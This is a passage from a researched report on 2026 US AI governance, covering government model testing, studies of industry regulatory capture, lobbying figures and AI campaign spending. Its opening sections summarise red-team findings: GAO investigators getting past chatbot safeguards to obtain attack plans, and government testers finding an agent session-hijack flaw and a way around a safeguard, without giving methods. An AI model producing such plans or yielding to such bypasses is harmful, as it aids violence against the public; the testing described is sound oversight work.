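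With only four tests, investigators who could beat a chatbot's safeguards half the time would still succeed every time in one study out of sixteen. GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results couldn't support a ranking of the companies. The small number of trials matters less for GAO's main finding, because one success is enough to show that a determined user can get past a safeguard, and GAO had one for each product.

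FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports a better objection from Anthropic, that GAO had no comparison group working without a chatbot and so couldn't measure uplift. Someone with a search engine, a library and the same 12 hours might have done nearly as well. OpenAI asked where the details in the plans had come from, which is a fair question because the investigators had added material of their own. CAISI's published tests also lack a comparison group working without AI.

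The companies' other replies were more defensive. All four said their products had improved since the spring. OpenAI reran the requests on its newer GPT-6 Astra and said the model refused the prompts that had earlier produced three answers falling short of its policies. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it moderates paid American accounts, the kind GAO had used, differently because they pose a lower risk. One company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and classed about a third of the responses as harmless and another third as refusals. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that the investigators had still obtained what they were looking for.

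| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Kimi K3, 2026 | GAO's covert test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | American and British institutes | American and British institutes | Congress's investigators |
| Developer's consent | Yes | Not needed for a model already on offer | None; the companies didn't know |
| What it measured | Biology, hacking and software skills; safeguards | Hacking skill | Whether a user could get past the safeguards and plan an attack |
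| Main omissions | Chemical weapons; uplift | Biology and chemistry; uplift | Uplift; enough trials to compare products |
| Publication | Four weeks after release | A week after release, before the planned release of the weights | Months after the test, when newer models were on sale |

A covert test can't be run on a model before release or show what the model would do with its safeguards off. But it examines the product that people use, including the filters and account checks around the model. GAO also has no agreement with the developers to protect, and it answers to Congress, so the White House can't tell it to stop publishing. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in January, has promised an early hearing on AI safety and is considering stricter testing requirements.

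### Whether a test has held up a release

Government testing has led companies to change their products. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and act for its user. The flaws could have let an attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The same month, Anthropic wrote that American and British government testers had found a general way around one of its safeguards, and that it had rebuilt the safeguard as a result. Both companies like to be seen cooperating, but they have little reason to invent flaws in their own products.

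Neither company said these repairs delayed a launch. No public record shows that a danger found in CAISI's testing delayed a model's release. Such a case could exist among the 40 or more evaluations, since nobody would have had to announce it.

GPT-5.6 may be the closest example of government testing affecting a release. The White House asked for a limited launch because of the model's advanced capabilities, and the general release followed on July 9, after OpenAI had worked closely with the government. Neither side has said whether officials learned of those capabilities from a government test or from OpenAI's own results. The delay was probably a couple of weeks, well within the 30 days the June order allows.

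Fable 5 was off the market for longer, from June 12 until Anthropic began restoring access on July 1. It returned with a new safeguard that detects the kind of request that caused the problem and passes it to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that this would frustrate users. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. "Approve" was an odd word to use four weeks after the president had disclaimed any licensing requirement, especially since the approval came after the launch.

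That episode began not with a government test but when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed a researcher's finding to the administration, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also sells its own AI models, so its motives are hard to read. Anthropic had an agreement with CAISI throughout. Neither Anthropic nor CAISI has said publicly whether CAISI tested Fable 5 before the launch or, if it did, whether it noticed the weakness.

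## Interview and text studies of industry influence

Most of what is known about the drafting of the June order and the September accord comes from a few unnamed people's accounts of a few days in Washington. Academic researchers have looked for industry influence over longer periods and with repeatable methods. They have interviewed policy experts and analysed news stories, Senate hearings and the comments that companies and others send to federal agencies. Their material mostly predates the June order, which never went through public comment.

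### Seventeen interviews in early 2024

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked what capture of American AI policy would look like and how companies were trying to achieve it. They say capture occurs when industry's influence on policymakers results in policy that goes against the public interest, which excludes both bad policy that industry didn't influence and good policy that a company lobbied for.

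Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five were with researchers, and the rest were with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe or Britain. They found interviewees through lists of experts, web searches and referrals, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of ways in which industries influence policy, and asked which mattered most in AI.

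In 15 of the 17 interviews, interviewees named agenda-setting, or steering which problems and remedies officials discuss, for example by warning that regulation would hand victory to China. They named advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, in 13. Academic capture, in which companies fund or promote researchers whose work then reaches officials, came up in ten. Information management, in which companies choose what officials get to know, came up in nine, with examples including OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Only four interviewees thought donations and gifts were important at the time.

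These numbers reflect what informed outsiders noticed, not what worked. Warnings about China are made in public, while donors' conversations with senators usually aren't, so experts outside the companies were likely to name agenda-setting more often. The prompt table may also have reminded people of things they would not have thought of themselves. Because the sample wasn't random, the result of 15 out of 17 can't be generalized to all AI policy experts.

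Interviews are useful for producing leads. One interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had left to become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. Anyone can check the dates and the guest list, but these wouldn't show whether the second representative made a difference.

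Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. This finding is more persuasive because the sample excluded company staff, who would have been most likely to deny capture. But there was very little federal AI policy to capture in early 2024.

### What has happened to their fears

Most of the interviewees feared that rules would be too weak or that there would be none at all. Several later events are consistent with these fears. Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement on his first day back in office, and the federal review that replaced it is voluntary. One fear was that regulation would amount to industry policing itself, which fairly describes the September accord. Another interviewee expected donations to become important. Since then, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg have all put money into political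 committees that favour the industry.

But an outcome the interviewees feared can have causes other than capture. Trump had promised to remove Biden's AI rules, and the interviews took place about nine months before he won the election. The interviewees also made no testable predictions. They were asked what might go wrong, and a long enough list of possible failures will match almost anything a government does.

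None of them thought that companies were trying to influence governance structures, meaning which body regulates, how much money it has and whether federal law overrides state law. But these became some of the main disputes of 2025 and 2026. Trump signed an order against state AI laws, some companies reportedly asked for the intelligence agencies to run the federal review, and Hassabis proposed a new regulator.

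Only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One dismissed the idea because AI developers had yet to make money from their products, and another because the cost of training a frontier model already kept newcomers out. The first reason no longer holds, now that California and New York can write laws for developers with $500 million in revenue. The second is weaker than it seemed, because open-weight models have come close to the leading models. The interviews are therefore poor evidence against Sacks's theory that the leading labs want to shut out rivals. A former congressional staffer anticipated a version of that theory, saying that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that their competitors have to match them. Karpf said much the same about Amodei two years later.

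### A hundred news stories

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, wanted to map the methods of capture and see which ones appear in news reports. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political contributions;
- conflicting involvement, such as the revolving door and officials who own shares in the companies they regulate;
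- market influence, such as setting standards through a monopoly;
- elusion of law, such as ignoring or misreading existing rules;
- influence over knowledge and public debate, such as funding research and hyping technology.

Two researchers read each of 100 articles and marked every mechanism of industry influence they found. They found 249 instances, counting each mechanism once per article. The most common categories were influence over debate and elusion of law. The researchers also recorded the arguments that accompanied the mechanisms. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

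The articles came from two places. The first 25 were a random draw from 100 that the researchers had shared in a private discussion forum, where they were collecting stories about AI regulation and capture. For the other 75, they searched Google News for stories about AI policy published around the European Union's negotiations over its AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The search returned 24,629 results. They kept only Reuters stories, then only those with certain words in the headline, including "Musk", "OpenAI", "antitrust" and "regulat". That left 683. Reading the headlines for relevance reduced these to 181, from which they sampled 75. (The team's own summary of the study says that all 100 articles came from around these events, which is true only of the 75.)

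This selection has a large effect. Lobbying appears in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door appears in 24% and 5% respectively. A researcher who shares stories about capture will naturally share more that mention lobbyists. Eleven of the Reuters stories contained no capture mechanism and the other 85% did, but that percentage covers only stories with headlines about companies and rules, and doesn't measure how often companies get their way.

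A rate of capture would need a different denominator, such as the number of policy decisions that companies could have influenced. Suppose companies in one country hold 100 private meetings with officials and reporters find out about five, while companies in another hold ten and reporters find out about all ten. Counting news stories would make the second country look twice as captured, although its companies met officials a tenth as often. Similarly, the 75 Reuters stories show an increase from about two mechanisms per article in the first two periods to about three in early 2025, but this could be because companies became more aggressive or because reporters paid more attention to them.

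The count also relied on difficult judgments. Before discussing their answers, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, some of the same in 44, and none of the same in 35. They resolved disagreements through discussion and dropped a mechanism if either thought the evidence was too thin. This catches mistakes, but another pair of readers might well have settled on different mechanisms.

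A broader objection is that the list includes conduct that may break the law without influencing it. If a company trains a model on copyrighted books and insists that this is legal, Birhane and colleagues can count it twice, as disregarding the law and as misinterpreting it. Carpenter and Moss's definition would exclude the case unless the company had also got the law changed or persuaded officials not to enforce it.

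Birhane and colleagues say they don't measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, but they want policymakers to treat it as an emergency. That is hard to justify without some idea of its extent. Their list is useful mainly for showing investigators where to look. An investigator who had only thought about lobbying might also check share ownership, since the study found four cases of officials who held a stake in a company while in office.

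### What witnesses and senators took for granted

Companies could influence policy without asking for anything if lawmakers already saw the technology as the companies did. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for such shared views in six AI oversight hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She read 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, grouped passages of one to six lines into themes, and found three beliefs that industry witnesses and senators had in common.

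The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman told the senators that his company's tools might one day help cure cancer, but that its current systems couldn't. At the next hearing the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the caveat.

They also treated AI as inevitable. Blumenthal said he didn't expect a pause in development, though some experts had called for one. Finally, they believed that American companies have to stay ahead because their technology carries American values. The head of a company that detects faked video warned against copying China's rules, and Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party.

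Leach argues that these beliefs came from industry and made stricter regulation seem impossible. Her quotations are good evidence that the two sides shared the beliefs, but weaker evidence that they came from industry. For example, she quotes an Nvidia executive saying that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third. Booker may have picked up the idea from industry elsewhere, or both may have been repeating a cliché.

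The witnesses were more varied than her description of them suggests. She writes that they "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", and at one point counts ten of 16, but her list has 21 names and labels only eight simply as tech industry. The others include academics, media executives and former insiders who criticised their old employers. Her largest estimate of AI's benefits, $14 quadrillion, comes from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who evidently also wanted strict rules, since he had signed the letter calling for a pause.

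Blumenthal is an even better example. In September 2023, while the hearings were under way, he and the Republican Josh Hawley published a framework for AI legislation that included licensing by an independent body. Altman had asked for a licensing agency at the first hearing. Congress passed neither idea, perhaps partly because of the shared beliefs. To find out, a researcher would need to compare how senators who held those beliefs acted with how the others did. Leach's method identifies beliefs that dominate a hearing, so it is also likely to miss moments when a senator disagreed.

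### Who brings evidence to agencies

Federal agencies ask for public comments on proposed rules and on questions that may never lead to a rule. Wagner's theory of information capture predicts that an industry will use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, four researchers at the University of Washington examined the comments companies submit.

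The researchers collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal requests about AI across ten agencies. They discarded mass mailings, duplicates, and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. This left 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and checked its accuracy against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

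Companies sent the most comments but cited relatively few sources. Among comments of the same length, those from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as those from individual companies. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate, so the companies may be leaving the legal arguments to them.

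The researchers also expected companies to cite their own work more than others did. Overall, 56% of commenters cited themselves at least once, but companies were not unusual in this. Just 38 organisations, only ten of them businesses, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. However, 64% of companies' citations to their own research papers were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities.

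The researchers find little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. That is reasonable for citations, but Wagner was worried about the total volume of material. If companies write longer comments, or more of them, adjusting for length removes part of that volume from the analysis. The researchers also left out appended reports, and they counted citations, not data. A company that sent an agency its own unpublished test results might cite nothing and still be the only party able to provide them. In a survey the researchers mention, 115 former Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) officials said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations.

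By contrast, an older study of 90 EPA rulemakings on toxic substances, by Wagner and two colleagues, found that regulated firms wrote the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*. AI policy has drawn in universities and advocacy groups, which may take less interest in rules on toxic substances. AI companies may also not need to put much effort into comments, because they have better ways of reaching officials.

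### Whether agencies favour business

Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, tested whether agencies do what commenters ask by comparing almost 1,700 comments with the content of more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business commenters influenced the final rules, and that their influence was greater when they submitted a larger share of the comments.

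The study has an advantage over the AI studies because it examines rules that agencies actually issued, and because it could have found that business had no special influence, as earlier studies did. But the rules have nothing to do with AI, and a statistical link between comments and rules has possible explanations other than influence. For example, companies may comment most when they expect an agency to give way.

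*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) divided 36 EPA rulemakings into their separate obligations, such as deadlines, exemptions and reporting duties, and linked 70,075 comments to the obligations they addressed. Most of the obligations that the EPA revised had received no comments. Within a rulemaking, neither the number of comments nor the type of commenter was clearly associated with how an obligation changed. However, rulemakings that received more comments tended to be revised more.

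Those results can all be true. Suppose a controversial rule with ten obligations receives 5,000 comments, all about five of them, and the agency revises three of those five and three of the other five. A quiet rule receives 50 comments, and the agency revises one obligation in ten. Across the two rules, comments seem to produce changes, but within the controversial rule, the agency revises the obligations that drew comments no more often than the ones that didn't.

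Agencies also answer comments without acting on them. Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* summarises, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies do this partly to protect themselves in court. *When Will They Listen?*, published by the Mercatus Center, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised about rules with a large economic impact. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, and substantive requests much less often. A company that wins half of its requests may therefore not have unusual influence if most of them were about wording.

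All the comment studies can also miss influence that occurs before the comment period. That period starts after the agency has written its proposal, so a company that shaped the proposal has nothing left to ask for. For example, the June order's ban on mandatory licensing was already in the May draft, after weeks of talks with companies, so comparing the draft with the signed text would show no change to it.

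Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, get somewhat closer to those private stages. Before publishing an important rule, an agency sends it to the White House budget office for review, and outside groups can ask for meetings there. Haeder and Yackee used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much the text of more than 1,500 regulations changed during the review. Lobbying was associated with change, and change was more likely when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* adds that business lobbyists typically want weaker protections. The center campaigns for stronger ones, but its account matches what most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared.

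Lobbyists' backgrounds may matter too. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) point out that scholars have yet to account for insider expertise in agency policymaking, where most lobbying takes place. If groups that employ former officials won more often, it could be because those officials have friends at the agency or because they know how to write a useful comment, and only the first would be a reason to worry about capture.

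### Comparing the studies

| Study | What it looks for | Could it have found none? | Does it link a request to a changed rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Bad policy caused by industry influence | Yes; most interviewees thought policy was not yet captured | No |
| Birhane and colleagues | Any of 27 mechanisms | In a single article, yes; in the forum sample, hardly | No |
| Leach | Beliefs shared by industry and senators | Unlikely, since the method seeks dominant themes | No |
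| *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* | An information advantage in public comments | Yes, and it mostly did | No |
| Yackee and Yackee | More influence for business than for others | Yes | Statistically, for rules outside AI |
| *Who Gets Heeded?* | Revisions that follow comments | Yes, and it mostly did | By obligation, for pollution rules |

The studies of AI agree most about framing. Experts described it in interviews, readers found it in news stories, and Leach heard it in the Senate, often as a warning about losing to China. This agreement counts for less because all three were observing the same public argument, and Birhane and colleagues had read Wei and colleagues before making their own list. Still, it suggests that the argument about China reached officials long before Sacks used it against the May draft.

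The studies also agree that companies mostly want lighter rules, which fits corrosive capture better than entry-barrier capture. But the samples end before the summer of 2026, when some of the largest labs began asking for binding oversight.

The studies define regulatory capture differently, and those with looser definitions find more of it. Wei and colleagues count only cases where industry caused a bad outcome, and most of their interviewees couldn't point to one. Birhane and colleagues require only a mechanism of capture, and found one in 89 of 100 articles. None of the AI studies meets all three of Carpenter and Moss's tests, because none shows that a company's action shifted a policy. The studies that link public comments to rules cover other industries, and their findings differ on whether business gets special treatment.

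### A design that could show influence

A better study would start with successive drafts of many AI rules and divide each into provisions, as Fan and Yao did. These would include the threshold for coverage, the length of a review, the choice of tester and the penalty for refusing. The researchers would then collect every dated request they could find, from companies and everyone else. They would need to include failed requests, because counting only successes makes any company look powerful.

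Reviewers who don't know who requested which changes would judge whether each change made a provision stricter or weaker, and whether it served a public interest that the researchers had written down beforehand. Software that measures how much text has changed can't make these judgments. The most important change to the June order replaced 90 days with 30, which such software would count as a very small edit.

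The basic comparison is between provisions that companies asked officials to weaken and provisions that nobody asked them to weaken:

influence = P(weakened | companies asked) − P(weakened | nobody asked)

Suppose companies asked officials to weaken 60 provisions, and officials weakened 24 of them (40%). Officials also weakened 28 of the 140 provisions that nobody had complained about (20%). At that 20% rate, officials would have weakened about 12 of the 60 without any requests, so the requests would account for at most about 12 of the 24 changes.

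Even those 12 might not be the result of company influence. Lobbyists concentrate on provisions that they think officials are willing to change, so the provisions they target differ from the rest from the start. Internal memos from before each request would show whether officials already favored the change. Comparing agencies that received the same request at different times would also help. If an agency made the change only after companies approached it, and agencies that had not been approached did not make it, influence would become the more likely explanation.

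A study also needs enough provisions to detect an effect. With 60 provisions of one kind and 140 of the other, it would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gap of 20 percentage points. The June order had only about half a dozen contested provisions, too few for an analysis of that order alone to separate lobbying from coincidence. Researchers would have to pool it with other federal documents, state bills and drafts of European rules, even though officials in different places respond to different pressures.

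The main obstacle is access to documents and meetings. The White House has withheld its framework, nobody has published the August draft order for a new regulator, and companies rarely disclose what they ask for in meetings. A smaller study could start now with the 40 requests for comment in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, all of which led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. Few of those responses are binding, but a researcher could check whose recommendations they adopted, and whether companies did better than universities that had submitted more evidence.

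## Lobbying, campaign money and public opinion

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, taking 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). AI companies had reported record lobbying in the months before the vote, and two rival campaign networks, both funded largely by people who build or invest in AI, had spent well over $100 million. Hashim (2026) argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation is now much more likely. Unlike the talks behind the June order, lobbying and campaign spending leave public records, so anyone can compare them with opinion polls.

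### What the companies report spending

A company that employs lobbyists in Washington must tell Congress every quarter roughly how much it spent, which subjects it raised and which parts of the government it contacted. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives the third-quarter figures from those three companies' filings, and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) gives Meta's. The figures below for Google and Microsoft are from the second quarter and come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

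| Company | Quarter of 2026 | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million |
| Google | April to June | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | April to June | $2.69 million |
| Nvidia | July to September | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | July to September | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | July to September | $1.53 million |

These sums add up to about $18 million a quarter, nearly twice CAISI's annual allocation. In the second quarter the six companies paid for 324 lobbyists, about three for every five members of Congress, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, notes that Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists four years earlier.

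Other counts are higher. Issue One puts spending by Alphabet, Google's parent, at $5.3 million for the second quarter, perhaps because it includes Alphabet's other businesses. The watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO) reports in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million together in the third quarter, but their own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of a tax-code definition of lobbying, while the other two use the definition in the lobbying law. That difference makes Nvidia's figure hard to compare with theirs, but it doesn't explain why POGO's total is higher than the sum of the three filings. POGO may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms report, which a company's own total should already include.

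Every count shows a rise. POGO found that the three companies spent 61% more than in the same quarter of 2025. Meta's spending barely changed between the second and third quarters, so the growth comes from firms that are new to Washington.

More lobbying doesn't necessarily mean that an industry is steering the government, because government action can also prompt lobbying. Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026) note in *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S*, a study of 836 large companies, that lobbying tends to increase when policymaking is most active. Anthropic set its lobbying record in the three months after the Commerce Department forced two of its models off the market, which would give any company a reason to lobby more.

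The filings also describe their subjects vaguely. Anthropic listed child-safety provisions, chip export controls, the order renaming AI and a bill on data centres' electricity costs. OpenAI listed cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, oversight of AI safety and antitrust protection for companies that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). A lobbyist would write the same words whether they wanted those assessments to last 90 days or to be scrapped. Filings also don't divide spending by subject, so nobody outside Meta knows how much of its $5.9 million went on frontier models. Some of it went on matters such as the Kids Online Safety Act, where Issue One says the company sought immunity from lawsuits.

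### Contacts that no filing shows

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a person counts as a lobbyist only if a client or employer pays them to lobby, they contact officials more than once, and lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their working time for that client or employer over three months. A chief executive working 60 hours a week works 780 hours in a quarter, so he could spend 150 of them talking to senators and cabinet members without having to register. His company should include the cost of his time in its reported lobbying spending, but it rounds the total to the nearest $10,000, so the cost of a ten-minute call to the president is too small to show up.

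The calls before and after the cancelled signing in May therefore don't have to appear in any filing. Sacks's call probably wouldn't have counted as lobbying even if he had made many more, since an investor who gives the president his own opinion isn't working for a client.

The act also exempts several kinds of contact that matter in AI policy, including a company's written answer to an official's request for specific information, comments on a proposed rule, and anything a person says as a member of a federal advisory committee. Issue One points out that Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen all sit on a White House advisory council. It also says that the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety in July 2026. If the two men asked for this, they might have done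 so without spending money or leaving a record.

The filings therefore record routine, salaried lobbying better than the kind of contact that reportedly changed the June order. A company whose chief executive can reach the president may even need fewer lobbyists, so low spending is not a sign of low influence.

### Two campaign networks

Most election money from the AI industry goes through super PACs. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't give the money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It must name its donors. Both of the main AI political networks also include a nonprofit group, which usually doesn't have to.

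Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) lists its largest named donors as Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, who gave $25 million, and Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each in 2025. One affiliate, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. HR NEWS describes the group as copying the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake, which raised a large fund, used some of it to punish a few opponents and spread the rest among allies in both parties.

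In response, two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First, which supports candidates who want stricter rules. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reports that Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit arm $40 million in 2026. That is about seven times what Anthropic reported spending on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year. Amodei gave $1 million of his own, and Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026) adds that Anthropic gave millions on condition that the group didn't use them for elections. Such a condition restrains a group less than it seems to, because if a nonprofit has $10 million from other donors and receives $10 million that it can spend only on education, it can move all of the other money to campaigns.

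| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter rules on AI |
| Main known donors | Greg and Anna Brockman, Andreessen, Horowitz | Anthropic, Amodei |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported the spending and results, using Public First's own figure for its total. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time.

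The win rates, 85% for Leading the Future and 59% for Public First, don't show whose money worked better. In March, Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* observed that Leading the Future was backing sure winners, while Public First was putting its money into close races. If, without Leading the Future's spending, 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning and the other eight each had a 40% chance, about 41 would still win on average. Similarly, if Public First's 17 candidates each had an even chance, ten would often win by luck.

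*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of election records for The Intercept, found that the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Backing a safe candidate does little to change who wins, but it can still benefit the donor afterwards. In an experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had an advocacy group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. When an office learned that the visitors were campaign donors, senior staff or the member were three to four times as likely to be available as when it knew only that they were constituents. This is good evidence that donating makes it easier to get meetings, but it doesn't show that meetings change votes.

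The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. They spent $21.3 million for and against him, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's figures. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June. His defeat is a doubtful example of an industry punishing a regulator, because by NDTV Profit's figures Public First spent $15 million to help him and Leading the Future $8 million to stop him, and he wasn't the favourite when the attacks began. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attacks had boosted his campaign.

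The victory also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million, and Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said in October that he wouldn't give again. Before the November vote, two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024 (UA.News, *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*). *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) described this as the largest bet by AI super PACs in the general election.

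Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed the state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. The spending might still get donors a sympathetic hearing.

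Of these two networks, the one that favours stricter rules spent more. This contradicts what Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". His claim is closer to the truth for the wider election. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts Andreessen and Horowitz's total giving at $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans' at $50 million. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. But these donors had many reasons to support Republicans, and taxes or cryptocurrency may have mattered to them as much as AI.

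Sacks would say that Anthropic is funding Public First to get rules that will burden its rivals, and the spending records could not disprove that. But if Public First succeeded, Anthropic would have to obey the rules too. Its $40 million also went to the side opposed by Leading the Future's donors, who include the president of its closest competitor. Entry-barrier capture would be more plausible if the two leading companies had funded the same side.

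Bot Mutiny also reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog has accused the super PAC of breaking disclosure rules. When a donor gives to the super PAC through a new company, the public record shows the company's name, so the list of known donors may leave out important ones.

### From government to industry and back

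David Sacks became Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser in January 2025 and kept an interest in his venture capital firm under ethics waivers. Kahn reports that he left the post in late March 2026 but was attending official briefings on the draft order in May. His case doesn't quite fit the usual worry about the revolving door, which is that officials go easy on an industry because they hope to work in it. Sacks came from the industry and returned to it while keeping his access to government. His views didn't change in office, so the industry hadn't won him over, though a critic could answer that it didn't need to because he already agreed with it.

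Sean Cooksey chaired the Federal Election Commission in 2024 and became counsel to Vice President Vance in January 2025. By June 2026 he had moved to the lobbying firm BGR, which published his comparison of the draft and final orders that month. Federal law generally bars senior officials from lobbying their old office for a year, but it lets them advise clients on how officials there think. His comparison is a small example of such advice. It was accurate and public, and a good lawyer who had never worked for Vance could have written much of it. His clients may be paying for his knowledge, his contacts or both.

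Government testers come from a small group of people who have often worked for the labs. Paul Christiano led a research team at OpenAI and then founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team became METR. In April 2024 he became the head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had also worked at OpenAI. Michael Kratsios was an executive at Scale AI before he became the president's science adviser in March 2025. Scale has since built a chemistry benchmark with CAISI, though there is no public evidence that Kratsios arranged it.

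Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, moved the other way, leaving in February 2025 and joining Anthropic within months. On De Chiara and Schwarz's theory, one should ask whether her institute was lenient. Under Kelly, it published the unflattering results on the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which a regulator hoping for a job there would have had reason to leave out. But the report came too late to affect the launch. Her case shows that an official could go on to work for a company whose model the institute had tested, but nothing in it suggests that this prospect affected the testing.

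A ban on such moves would make it harder to hire experts. Christiano knew how to test models because he had worked with the people who build them, and an agency with $10 million a year can't easily train its own experts. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how changes in CAISI's leadership and staff have affected its independence. A useful answer would list who had worked on which company's models and whether they later tested those models.

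### What voters say they want

The Future of Life Institute, a group worried that AI could threaten humanity's survival, published a poll of Republican voters on May 22, 2026, the day after Trump called off the signing. Kahn reports that 79% wanted the government to test AI models before release to ensure they are safe, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that pose a national security threat.

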